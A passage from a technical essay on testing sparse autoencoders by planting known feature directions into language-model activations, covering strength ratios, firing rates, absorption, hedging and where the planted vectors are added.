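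Applying the same random rotation to all the borrowed directions preserves the angles between them but makes each one point in a random direction relative to the background activations. The set can then include groups of similar directions without duplicating features the model already has. However, the rotation also removes any tendency for the directions to lie where the activations vary most.

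The choice of SAE matters too. Lee and Heimersheim found that decoder directions from SAEs with fewer active latents had a larger effect on GPT-2's predictions. Some SAEs' directions had more effect than the covariance-matched baseline and others had less, so decoder directions are not a uniform standard of realism.

### Concept vectors from labelled text

The last source uses human labels. For example, an experimenter might subtract the average activation on English text from the average on French text and plant the difference. This vector should be related to something the model represents, and finding it doesn't require an SAE.

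But the concept vector is usually a mixture of features. Lee and Heimersheim note that if activations are weighted sums of features, the difference between two activations is a weighted sum of every feature whose strength differs between them. Averaging over many texts cancels the differences unrelated to the label but keeps those that correlate with it. Suppose French text raises a "French" feature by 4, an "accented letters" feature by 2 and a "places in France" feature by 1, and the three feature directions are at right angles to each other. The concept vector then has length √21 ≈ 4.6 and a cosine of 0.87 with the "French" feature.

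An SAE that already has latents for all three features could reconstruct the planted vector exactly without learning a new latent. Under a score that requires one matching latent, this might count as a failure, or the existing "French" latent might count as a success. This makes concept vectors the least identifiable source, although the labels show roughly where the concept occurs naturally.

Directions found using labels are probably less biased toward SAEs' existing strengths than decoder directions are. On their synthetic benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the true labels for the 4,096 most frequent features to train simple classifiers, called probes. The probes had an average F1 score (which combines missed firings and false alarms) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Labels can therefore pick out features that SAEs represent poorly. However, human labels for features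 such as French or sarcasm contain errors, unlike the labels in this benchmark. A probe's weights are also the wrong vector to plant, because they give the best direction for reading a feature, which can differ from the direction the feature adds to the activation.

### The strength ratio

A planted magnitude means little without knowing how much the background varies along the same direction. Let S be the background's covariance matrix, a d × d table that has each coordinate's variance on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. The variance of the readings along u is uᵀSu, so the strength ratio is

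r = a / √(uᵀSu)

For a random direction, the average variance has a simple form. Written out,

uᵀSu = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢuⱼSᵢⱼ

When i and j differ, uᵢuⱼ is positive as often as negative and averages zero. The squares uᵢ² add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each averages 1/d. Only the diagonal terms remain:

average of uᵀSu = (S₁₁ + S₂₂ + … + S_dd) / d = trace(S) / d

The trace is the total variance. For random directions orthogonal to PC1, the average is the content variance divided by d − 1.

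In GPT-2, d is 768 and PC1's share of the variance is 0.970. Setting the total variance to 1, an average random direction has a variance of 1/768 ≈ 0.0013 and a standard deviation of 0.036. Orthogonal to PC1, the variance is 0.030/767 ≈ 0.000039 and the standard deviation is 0.0063. A planted magnitude of 0.1 then has these strength ratios:

| Planted direction | Background standard deviation | Strength ratio |
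|---|---|---|
| PC1 itself | 0.985 | 0.1 |
| Average random direction | 0.036 | 2.8 |
| Average covariance draw with PC1 removed | at least 0.010 | at most 9.5 |
| Average random direction orthogonal to PC1 | 0.0063 | 16 |

The second and fourth rows describe almost the same vectors. Their ratios differ because even a nearly perpendicular direction picks up PC1 variance. An encoder can avoid this variance by reading along the planted direction with its PC1 component removed. This loses almost none of the planted signal, and the feature then stands out by about 16 standard deviations in both cases. The ratio of 2.8 makes the random direction seem much harder to detect than it is.

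It also hides large differences between directions. Because the overlap with PC1 varies by chance, a magnitude of 0.1 gives ratios from about 1.4 to 15 for the middle 90% of random directions. Sorting planted features by this ratio would mostly sort them by their chance overlap with PC1.

### Differences between tokens

Averaging over tokens hides even more variation. Suppose the 1.4% of GPT-2 tokens with massive values account for all of PC1's variance. They must then lie about 8.4 units from the other tokens along PC1, because 0.014 × 0.986 × 8.4² ≈ 0.97. Along a typical random direction, this gap shifts their readings by about 0.3, three times the planted magnitude. The readings of the other 98.6% of tokens vary by only about 0.006, so the overall standard deviation of 0.036 describes neither group.

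For a feature that fires on ordinary tokens, it makes more sense to calculate S from ordinary tokens alone, after dropping first tokens or filtering by length, depending on the model. Even then, activations vary more along a given direction in some kinds of text than in others, so it helps to calculate the ratio separately for the tokens that will receive the feature.

Scaling by total norm, for example by setting every planted vector to 10% of the typical activation length, is even more misleading. With the total variance set to 1, the root-mean-square distance from the average activation is also 1, so the 10% rule gives each planted vector a length of 0.1. But outside PC1 the typical distance is only √0.03 ≈ 0.17, so the planted vector is more than half as long as the typical variation among ordinary tokens in all those remaining directions combined.

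The size of the distortion depends on the model. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B both have 3,584 dimensions, but PC1 holds 69.3% of the variance in Gemma and 99.9% in Qwen. Under the same 10% rule, the average strength ratio orthogonal to PC1 is about 11 in Gemma and 180 in Qwen. If an SAE recovered more planted features in Qwen, the scaling rule alone could explain the difference.

In GPT-2's own units, Delisle and Tan's reconstruction errors imply a total standard deviation of about 360, so a vector of magnitude 0.1 has length 36. Lee and Heimersheim measured an average distance of 81.6 between two real activations one layer earlier. The standard deviation along an average direction orthogonal to PC1 is about 2.3, so a strength ratio of 3 would require a planted vector of length 7.

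The strength ratio does not fully determine how hard a feature is to recover. SAEs are trained to reduce reconstruction error, and missing a feature that fires on a small share p of tokens adds roughly pa² to the error per token, whatever the background's variance along u. Learning one feature can therefore reduce the error much more than learning another with the same ratio. A covariance draw needs a magnitude at least 1.7 times as large to have the same ratio as a random direction orthogonal to PC1, and missing it then adds at least 2.8 times as much error. A test should report both a and r, and ideally vary one while holding the other constant.

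### Fixed and variable magnitudes

A planted feature can have the same magnitude every time it fires or a different one on each token. Synthetic studies have done both. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives every feature in a sample the same weight. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a shifted exponential distribution, which has a minimum and a long tail of larger values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw each magnitude from a normal distribution and replace negative values with zero. The average magnitude in their study ranges from 5 for the most frequent features to 4 for the rarest.

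A fixed magnitude makes it easy to find the strength at which recovery begins. An experimenter can plant the same features at ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and plot the results. But real features vary in strength, and an encoder is most likely to miss weak firings.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of the firing magnitudes from 0.5 to 10 in the synthetic benchmark, SAEs learned directions closer to the true ones but became worse at detecting when the features fired. They attribute the first effect to occasional strong firings, which make a direction more salient, and the second to weak firings, which are hard to tell apart from the overlap of other features.

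Part of the effect may come from how the study generated the magnitudes. For a feature with an average magnitude of 5 before negative values are cut off, raising the standard deviation to 10 roughly quadruples the average squared magnitude, so the feature also matters much more to the reconstruction loss. About 31% of the feature's nominal firings then have zero magnitude. The study's definition still counts these as firings, although no SAE could detect them. A hybrid test can avoid both problems by keeping the average squared magnitude constant and setting a minimum magnitude above zero.

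### How many directions to plant

Planting more features gives a more precise estimate of the recovery rate. If an SAE recovers half of the planted features, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with 15 features and about 4 with 150. But each planted feature also changes the background activations for all the others.

The variance that planted features add is one limit on their number and strength. A feature with a fixed magnitude a that fires on a share p of tokens adds p(1 − p)a² to the variance. In the GPT-2 example, with p = 0.01 and a = 0.1, each feature adds about 0.0001. A hundred of them would increase the total variance by only 1%, but the content variance by 33%. If the experimenter allows at most a 5% increase in content variance (an arbitrary limit), they can plant about 15 features at this magnitude, or about 240 at a magnitude of 0.025 (a strength ratio of 4).

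The number of planted features active on each token also matters. At a firing rate of 1%, 100 planted features fill one of the 64 places in a TopK SAE on average, but 2,500 would fill 25. At the firing probability of 0.2 used in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2,500 features would put 500 on average in each 640-dimensional activation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that SAEs generally can't recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. A test with hundreds of planted features per token would therefore create much of the difficulty it was meant to measure.

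Several features planted on one token can also form an unnatural combination. In the GPT-2 experiment by Giglemiani and colleagues, activations built from arbitrary SAE latents of suitable frequency still differed from real ones. The model's response changed fastest at step 50, compared with step 41 for real activations. Choosing latents with realistic angles to the strongest active one lowered this to step 43. Even these activations were less robust to small disturbances than real ones. The experiment did not measure SAE recovery, but it is a reason to plant features mostly on separate tokens unless the test is about their interaction.

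Dictionary size also limits how many directions can be planted. In an SAE with 3,072 latents, 15 planted features can each take up one latent with little effect on the rest, but 2,500 would take up most of the dictionary. The angles between planted directions limit the number much less. Among 100 random directions in 768 dimensions, a direction's cosine with its nearest neighbor is typically about 0.1, and among 2,500 it is still only about 0.13.

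An experimenter who needs 150 features can plant them in ten separate runs of 15, with the same background each time. This requires training ten SAEs instead of one, but keeps the activations in each run close to the originals. The experimenter can also plant the same feature both alone and alongside others, to measure directly how much the other planted features interfere with its recovery.

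## Choosing when the planted features are active

Two planted features with the same magnitude and equally random directions can differ greatly in how easy they are to recover if one fires often and at random while the other fires rarely or only alongside one of the model's own features. When features fire also determines what else a test can measure, such as whether automatic descriptions of latents are correct.

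### Coin flips and runs

The simplest method is to activate the planted feature on each token independently with probability p, regardless of the text. No real feature then occurs with the planted one more often than expected by chance, so a latent that fires on the tokens where the planted feature is active has almost certainly learned that feature and not something related to it.

Features of real text often last longer than one token. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that after a latent fired in ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the activations on the following tokens still had a larger than average component along its decoder direction. This effect faded more slowly in continuous documents than in sentences taken from different documents, so it probably partly reflects the subject of the passage. Luo and colleagues then trained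 SAEs in which each latent had an adjustable memory of its earlier strengths. Training gave most latents a short memory and a few a long one.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* that SAE features persist for longer in deeper layers. A realistic set of planted features would therefore have mostly short runs and a few long ones, with longer runs in deeper layers.

An experimenter can generate runs by switching an inactive feature on with probability q at each token and keeping an active one on with probability s. The average run is then 1/(1 − s) tokens long, and the firing rate is q/(q + 1 − s). For runs averaging 20 tokens and a firing rate of 1%, s is 0.95 and q is about 0.0005. Five million tokens would then contain about 50,000 firings in 2,500 runs.

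An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, so it cannot use the order of the tokens. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), the SAE's training objective treats latents as independent across tokens and assumes about the same number are needed at every position. For such an SAE, runs matter mainly because all the tokens in a run share a subject. A latent may learn part of that subject along with the planted direction, especially if there are few runs. For an SAE with a memory, coin flips would be a poor test because a planted feature's earlier activations would not help predict its later ones.

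### Timing taken from the text or from a latent

A planted feature can also fire on a visible property of the text, such as every number or every word inside quotation marks. Only this kind of timing can test automatic explanations, in which a language model reads the passages where a latent fires most strongly and describes what they have in common. The test needs a correct description to compare against, such as "numbers", and a feature planted by coin flips has none. The experimenter can apply the model's description and the true rule to new text and count how often they agree. It helps to give the explaining model the true firing record as well, because if it cannot work out the rule even from that, the SAE is not the cause of the failure. No such test appears to have been published.

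The language model probably represents numbers already. If its own number feature fires on exactly the same tokens as the planted one, even a wide SAE cannot separate the two, and a single latent can represent their sum. An arbitrary rule, such as planting on words whose second and last letters are the same, makes this overlap less likely but is harder to describe. Planting on a random half of the numbers lets the SAE separate the two features, but the planted feature then occurs only when the model's own feature does, which SAEs handle badly.

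The timing can also come from a latent in an existing SAE, so that the planted feature fires whenever the latent does. This gives the feature a natural firing rate, runs of consecutive active tokens and relationships with other features, without a hand-written rule. But it also copies the latent's mistakes, and the planted feature again coincides with something in the background. An experimenter could remove that coincidence, while keeping the rate and the runs, by recording where the latent fires in one passage and planting the feature at the same positions in an unrelated passage of equal length.

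### Firing rate and the cost of a latent

An SAE has too few latents to give one to every feature, but an experimenter can use the reconstruction loss to estimate roughly which features it will leave out. If a rare planted feature has magnitude a and is active on a fraction p of tokens, leaving it out adds about pa² to the average squared error per token. The experimenter can compare this increase with the error that an average latent removes.

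Take GPT-2 again with the total variance set to 1, of which 0.03 is content variance. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained had 3,072 latents and missed about 14% of the content. They therefore explained 0.0258 of the variance, or 8.4 millionths per latent on average. These are the corresponding values for planted features:

| Magnitude a | Strength ratio | Firing rate p | pa², in millionths | Firings in 5 million tokens |
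|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.01 | 100 | 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.001 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.01 | 6.3 | 50,000 |
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 5,000 |

The strength ratios are for an average random direction orthogonal to PC1. At a magnitude of 0.1, a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 is worth slightly more to the SAE than an average latent. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 is worth about 1/84 as much as an average latent, so the SAE will probably leave it out.

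A lack of data would not be the main reason, because someone who knew which 50 tokens contained the rare feature could estimate its direction by averaging them. The background content would mostly cancel, leaving a random vector of length about √(0.03/50) ≈ 0.024 added to the planted vector of length 0.1, so the average would have a cosine of 0.97 with the true direction. If the 50 tokens came in five runs of ten, and tokens in the same run shared half of their content variance, the cosine would fall to about 0.87.

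The cost per latent is a yardstick, not a theorem. In particular, a planted feature only has to be worth more than the least useful latent, not the average one. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a way to estimate the difference. They treat training as a choice of how many latents nᵢ to assign to each feature i, so as to minimize

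Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on feature i when it has nᵢ latents. If every feature is a single direction of equal strength, the best choice is to give one latent each to the most frequent features until the latents run out. With unequal strengths, the same reasoning ranks features by pa².

In one of their simulations, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.5. The error is then proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of latents, and the last latent reduces it by about the remaining error divided by 2N. For the GPT-2 SAE, that is 0.0042/(2 × 3,072), or about 7 × 10⁻⁷. At a magnitude of 0.1, the break-even firing rate would be about 0.00007 using the last latent, compared with 0.0008 using the average latent. Between these two rates, recovery is hard to predict.

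The model assumes that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features are at right angles. It also shows how a real background could raise the threshold, since some features may be manifolds, which span a curve or surface instead of a single direction. An SAE can keep reducing its loss by covering a circle with dozens of latents. In another simulation, the SAE used so many of its 100 million latents on one very common manifold that it found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether this happens in real language models. If it does, an SAE might miss a planted feature that is worth more than the average latent.

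### Whether larger dictionaries find rarer features

The yardstick implies that wider SAEs should recover rarer planted features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a result of this kind, which they call the recovery principle. They suppose that activations are sums of fixed "atomic" features, or atoms, and show that larger dictionaries recover a growing list of the most prevalent ones. If the dictionary has m latents, it recovers atom i whenever

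pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the sum of the firing rates of all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that depends on the required accuracy but not on m.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Every activation must be a sum of K atoms with no remainder, and small groups of atoms must not nearly cancel. For any two atoms, each must sometimes occur without the other. The strengths must be spread over the range from 0 to 1, with none too rare or too common. The dictionary must also use the same K and come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. Engels and colleagues found a nonlinear remainder in real activations, so these probably break the first condition.

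The guarantee is also weak. T(m) is the average number of atoms per input that fall outside the m most common. A language-model activation could easily contain several such atoms, and if C is at least 1, no feature could meet the condition, because a firing rate cannot exceed 1. Even if the frequencies fall as 1/i², the guarantee for a dictionary of 10,000 latents covers only about 100 atoms, multiplied by an unknown constant. SAEs recovered far more than this in the paper's simulations.

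Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%. The largest SAEs also recovered both general and specific categories best, such as words beginning with "a" and words beginning with "ab".

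These results agree with the recovery principle, but persistent directions are only indirect evidence because nobody knows the true atoms of an embedding model. The tests also did not cover the residual stream. A hybrid test could fill both gaps by planting features of equal magnitude at a range of firing rates and training SAEs of several widths. The yardstick gives a rough prediction for GPT-2. With four times as many latents, the average latent can explain at most 0.03/12,288, or 2.4 millionths, so the break-even rate at a magnitude of 0.1 should fall from about 0.0008 to 0.00024 or less.

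### Provoking absorption

Wider SAEs can also make some features harder to recover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes latents that seem to represent a general feature but don't fire on some of its examples. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent for tokens starting with "S" does not fire on "short". A separate latent for "short" fires instead, and it has absorbed part of the general feature, in that its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction.

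Absorption happens because it reduces the number of active latents. If a parent feature v and its child u are at right angles and both have strength 1, representing them separately takes two active latents with a total strength of 2. A single latent along v + u gives an equally good reconstruction with a strength of 1.41, and the latent for v can stay off. Both an L1 penalty and a TopK limit therefore favor absorption.

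Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. One feature fired on 25% of samples and the others on 5%. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. When one of the rarer features fired only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on samples where both were active. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

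To provoke absorption in real activations, an experimenter can plant u on a random fifth of the tokens that start with "S". Choosing tokens at random is better than choosing a word such as "short", which may already have a latent that has absorbed the parent. Spelling is also a better way to identify the parent than an SAE's "starts with S" latent, which may already fail to fire on some "S" tokens. For comparison, the experimenter would train another SAE with u planted at the same overall rate on tokens unrelated to "S". If the "S" latent stops firing where u is present only in the SAE trained with u on "S" tokens, absorption is the likely cause.

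The planted latent can appear to fail this test even if it fires on exactly the right tokens. When the planted feature and its parent have equal magnitudes, the latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with u. The planted magnitude must be about twice the parent's for the cosine to reach 0.89.

### Provoking hedging

Hedging is the tilt a latent acquires when an SAE does not give a correlated feature its own latent. It is easy to confuse with absorption, but *Feature Hedging* lists several differences. Reconstruction error causes hedging, while sparsity pressure causes absorption. Hedging gets worse in narrower SAEs and absorption in wider ones. Hedging adds the missing feature to both the encoder and the decoder of the existing latent, whereas absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder. Hedging also does not require one feature to depend completely on the other.

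In the paper's toy example, a single latent had to represent two features. If the second feature fired with probability 0.2 when the first was present and 0.1 when it was absent, the latent included a positive amount of the second unless the L1 penalty was high. When the probabilities were reversed, the latent included a negative amount of the second, even with a higher penalty.

The same probabilities work for a planted partner. Suppose a real feature has strength 1 along v and the planted one has strength 1 along u. The planted feature averages 0.1 on tokens without v, which the SAE's offset absorbs, and 0.2 on tokens with v. The best single latent therefore points along v + 0.1u and has a cosine of about 0.1 with u. That is about three times the typical value for a random direction in GPT-2, so one such tilt would be hard to tell from chance, but the average over a dozen planted partners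 would be clear. The planted feature should also be less useful to the SAE than its least useful latent, so that the SAE doesn't give u its own latent.

Planting a known direction u makes hedging easier to measure, because the experimenter can measure the tilt directly in one trained SAE. Without known directions, the team had to add 64 latents to an SAE, continue training, and check how much the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

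Too few active latents per token can cause similar mixing even if the dictionary is wide enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built toy data with five features, two of them active on average. They started an SAE from the correct solution but limited it to 1.8 active latents, and training moved it towards mixtures of correlated features. Planted features could cause the same problem if many of them fire on the same tokens. Varying both k and the dictionary width would help separate the two causes.

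### Planting whole families

A more elaborate test would plant several related features at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, predict when an SAE should represent such a family by its shared direction instead of by its members. They also call this absorption, although it differs from the gaps that Chanin and colleagues found. Each child has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the shared parent direction, the rᵢ are at right angles to v and to one another, and α sets how distinct the children are. If k children are active, giving each its own latent produces no error but uses k latents. Using only v takes one latent but leaves an error of α²k. With a cost of λ for every active latent, the shared direction is cheaper when

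α²k + λ < λk, or λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.33 with four.

Zhang and colleagues first simulated 30 combinations of family size and α, and the predicted switching point was always within 5.3% of the observed one. This check compared the two strategies without training any SAEs, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they switched within one step of the predicted sparsity setting in 12 of 16 cases. All four misses involved families of 16, where the SAEs learned the parent direction as well as separate directions for what distinguishes the children.

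The evidence from real activations is weaker. The team chose in advance to measure whether one latent responded most strongly to most members of a word family in Pythia-160M. They needed this measure to correlate with the predicted threshold at −0.6 or lower, but the correlation was +0.41, partly because family size distorted the measure. They then developed a measure based on decoder directions and finalized it before testing new families, where it gave correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. These results support a link between the theory and the learned directions, but the model's true parent and child directions remain unknown.

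Planting a family in real activations would supply those directions and let the experimenter vary α and the number of active children. But judging success by direction alone would be misleading. At α = 0.5, the parent direction has a cosine of 0.89 with every child, so one latent for the whole family could appear to have recovered every member.

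## Where the vectors are added and what is retrained

After choosing which features to plant, an experimenter must decide where to add their vectors. They can add them to saved activations, add them to a model's activations while it runs, or change the model's weights so that it produces the vectors. They must also decide whether to train a new SAE on the altered activations or pass them through an existing one.

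### Adding vectors to stored activations

In the simplest version, the experimenter runs the model on text, saves the activations at one layer, and adds the planted vectors afterwards. The model has already finished running, so the vectors can't affect later layers. The SAE receives x + au on the chosen tokens, so the whole answer key stays exact. The experimenter can reuse the saved activations for an unplanted run and any number of planted ones.

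Adding the vector inside a running model and reading the same layer gives the same result as adding it to saved activations. A token's activation at one layer depends only on earlier layers, so a vector added to one token there can't affect other tokens until the next layer. The exception is text the model generates under the change, because the altered words are fed back in at the first layer. Planting in a running model is therefore useful only if the SAE reads a later layer.

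### Adding vectors inside a running model

Suppose the experimenter adds au after layer L and records activations after a later layer M. Each layer in between adds its own result, g, to the residual stream. The difference between the planted and unplanted runs on a planted token is then

Δ = au + Σₘ [ gₘ(planted run) − gₘ(unplanted run) ]

where the sum covers layers L + 1 to M. The planted vector is still there, but the later layers' reactions can strengthen it, turn it or partly cancel it. Running the model twice on the same text gives Δ exactly. It can differ from token to token, though, because the reactions depend on the rest of the activation.

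The change that an added vector makes to the activations can rotate substantially in later layers. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) added concept vectors at layer 28 of a Gemma 2 9B model that they had fine-tuned to report such additions. Between layers 28 and 41, the resulting changes for 18 concepts rotated towards a common direction, and their cosine with it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.75. At layer 41, the original vector had a cosine of only 0.44 with the actual change. A linear map with an offset, fitted on 140 concepts, predicted the change for 28 others with a cosine of 0.85. A similar map worked almost as well with the fine-tuning switched off, so the fine-tuning probably isn't the only cause of the rotation.

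With that much rotation, a latent at layer 41 that matched the arriving difference perfectly would have a cosine of 0.44 with u, and a test that compared it with u might count it as a miss. It makes more sense to compare latents with the average measured Δ for each planted feature than with u. The differences for separate planted features could also become more similar. If two differences each have a cosine of 0.75 with the common direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.75² ≈ 0.56.

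A planted vector can also affect later tokens, because attention carries information forward from earlier ones. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a vector to every token in one of nine sentences, then trained a linear classifier to identify the sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt, where they had added nothing. In OLMo 3 32B, with a vector four times as long as a typical activation, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time. Even in networks with random weights, at twice that strength, it was right 21.5% of the time after 256 further tokens, compared with 10.9% without an added vector. A late-layer latent that fires on tokens where nothing was planted may therefore be detecting a real trace of the planted vector. An ordinary SAE test would plant much shorter vectors, which should leave fainter traces.

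### Activation plateaus

Later layers can also suppress a planted vector. In theory, a network that computes with overlapping features needs some way to ignore the small false readings that each active feature causes along the others. Heimersheim and Mendel looked for signs of this error correction in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). They took the last token's activation early in GPT-2, using ten-token passages, and rotated it in random directions without changing its length. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started instead from a random vector with the mean and covariance of real activations, the predictions began to change immediately.

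The flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. Untrained networks don't seem to have activation plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that such regions emerge during training and that their boundaries sharpen as training continues and as models get larger.

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that plateaus were shorter in the direction of another real activation than in a random direction. Heimersheim later added a note expressing less confidence in this result, because the better baselines in Lee and Heimersheim might explain most of the difference.

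A more careful test came in 2026. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared pairs of directions with mixtures of the two. For each direction they found the angle at which a late layer's activation had changed by a set amount. They then fitted

(s cos φ / s₁)ᵖ + (s sin φ / s₂)ᵖ = 1

where s₁ and s₂ are the sines of the angles needed along the two pure directions, φ sets the mixture, and s is the sine of the angle that the mixture needs. If p = 2, mixing the directions makes no difference. If p is above 2, a mixture needs a stronger push than a pure direction, as one would expect if the model is set up to respond to those directions in particular. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the push has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as strong, which gives the last column here:

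| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between labelled texts | 2.42 | 6% |
| Decoder directions of the most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 4% |
| Directions optimized for a large later effect | 2.21 | 3% |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 1% |

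The result for labelled texts also held in five other models. The effect is small, perhaps partly because none of these directions is exactly a feature. In a toy network with known features, p was 3–3.4 for the true directions and 2.3–2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

Random directions are the easiest planted features to identify, but they are also the ones later layers are most likely to treat as noise. A random vector that an SAE recovers easily at layer L might leave little trace at a later layer M.

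Later layers may pull altered activations back towards normal ones. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, replaced real activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance. Real activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, but the replacements often shrank. At the best layer of each model, growth alone distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. After more layers, the replacements began to grow at nearly the normal rate. The replacements were entirely artificial, so the pull could well be weaker on a real activation with one small planted vector.

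### Activations built from SAE latents

The GPT-2 study by Giglemiani and colleagues combined Heimersheim and Mendel's two tests to see whether activations assembled from SAE latents behave like real ones. The team pushed 1,000 real activations towards other real activations, random vectors and several kinds of SAE-built target. The simplest method for building a target assigned the latent strengths of a real activation to randomly chosen latents. Another replaced each active latent with one of the ten closest to it in firing frequency. The structured method also copied the angle between each latent and the strongest one.

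The structured targets came closest to real ones. The team compared each type's distribution of the step at which the model's response changed fastest with the distribution for real targets, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 0 means they are identical). The structured targets scored 0.11, the frequency-matched ones 0.28 and random vectors 0.45.

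But the structured targets were also closer to the starting points, so the change comes sooner. When the team measured each push relative to the distance to its target, the structured recipe scored 0.22 and the frequency-matched one 0.27. Randomly chosen latents scored 0.19, slightly better than either. The evidence that angles between latents matter is therefore weaker than the first comparison suggests.

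In the plateau test, the team started from each kind of activation, pushed it in random directions and recorded how far it had to go before the final layer moved by 20 units. Real activations could be pushed farthest. Structured ones could be pushed about as far as random vectors, and frequency-matched ones less far. The test covered only one layer of one small model, but its results are a reason to plant a few vectors in a real activation instead of rebuilding the whole activation from latents.

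If an SAE at a later layer misses a planted feature, the model may have erased the feature before that layer. An experimenter can check this by training a simple classifier on the same activations to predict where the feature was planted. If the classifier fails too, the miss is poor evidence against the SAE.

### Changing the weights

The third option is to change the model so that it writes the planted direction itself. The smallest such change is a rank-one adapter, which adds (q·h)v to the output of one part of the network, where h is that part's input, q is the direction the adapter reads and v is the direction it writes. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) trained adapters of this kind to respond to a trigger, such as a common word. They fired on 125 of 128 new prompts containing the trigger (97.7%) and on 38 of 1,920 control sentences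 (2.0%).

The exact direction the adapter writes can be read from its weights, but when it writes that direction is less certain. Even a 2% error rate matters if the trigger is rare. If 1% of passages contain the trigger, the adapter fires correctly on 0.98% of all passages and wrongly on 1.98%, so about two-thirds of its firings are mistakes. If the answer key listed only the triggers, an SAE that detected the written direction perfectly would look unreliable. The experimenter should instead record the adapter's output on every token and use that as the answer key.

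Training can also produce a v that the experimenter didn't intend. Fixing v in advance and training only q would avoid this but would make the adapter less flexible.

More extensive training can make the model rely on what the experimenter installs. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) trained 16 on/off signals into fixed places in a 3,072-dimensional residual stream. The model came to depend on them and lost some of its own redundant encodings of the same information. This partly answers the objection that a model makes no use of planted features, but the training also changes the rest of the activations, so the original model's activations are no longer an exact unplanted version of the new ones.

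Fine-tuning may also plant something simpler than intended. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, could act much like a single steering vector. Vectors extracted from the fine-tuned weights matched LoRA's performance at early layers, though with more variation and worse generalization. If a model adds the same vector to every token, a new SAE can absorb it into its offset c, so a planted feature has to be absent from some of the data for the SAE to need a latent for it.

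Even a feature that is active only some of the time can be crowded out by the model's other features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) deals with crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once, here a model before and after fine-tuning. When the number of active latents was limited, the active ones were mostly shared by both models, and latents specific to fine-tuning were rarely active. To correct this, the paper adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations. An experimenter who plants features by changing the weights could face the same problem.

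### Training a new SAE or using a frozen one

Training an SAE from scratch on the altered activations tests whether the training method discovers the planted direction without being given it. Passing the same activations through a frozen SAE, trained before the planting, tests how a fixed dictionary represents that direction.

A frozen SAE can hardly recover a random planted direction. Among 3,072 latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest one typically has a cosine of about 0.13 with the planted direction. At its best strength, that latent could reconstruct less than 2% of the vector's squared length. Several latents together could do somewhat better, but most of the vector would probably end up in the reconstruction error. The SAE had no opportunity to learn the direction, so missing it doesn't count as a failure of discovery.

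Frozen SAEs are more useful for directions they already contain. If u is the decoder direction of an existing latent, the experimenter can add it at known strengths a and check whether the latent's activation rises by a. The latent's pre-activation rises by a(w·u), where w is its encoder direction, which equals a only if w·u = 1. Training doesn't guarantee this. In a TopK SAE, the planted vector can also push another latent out of the k largest.

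### Steering vectors in frozen SAEs

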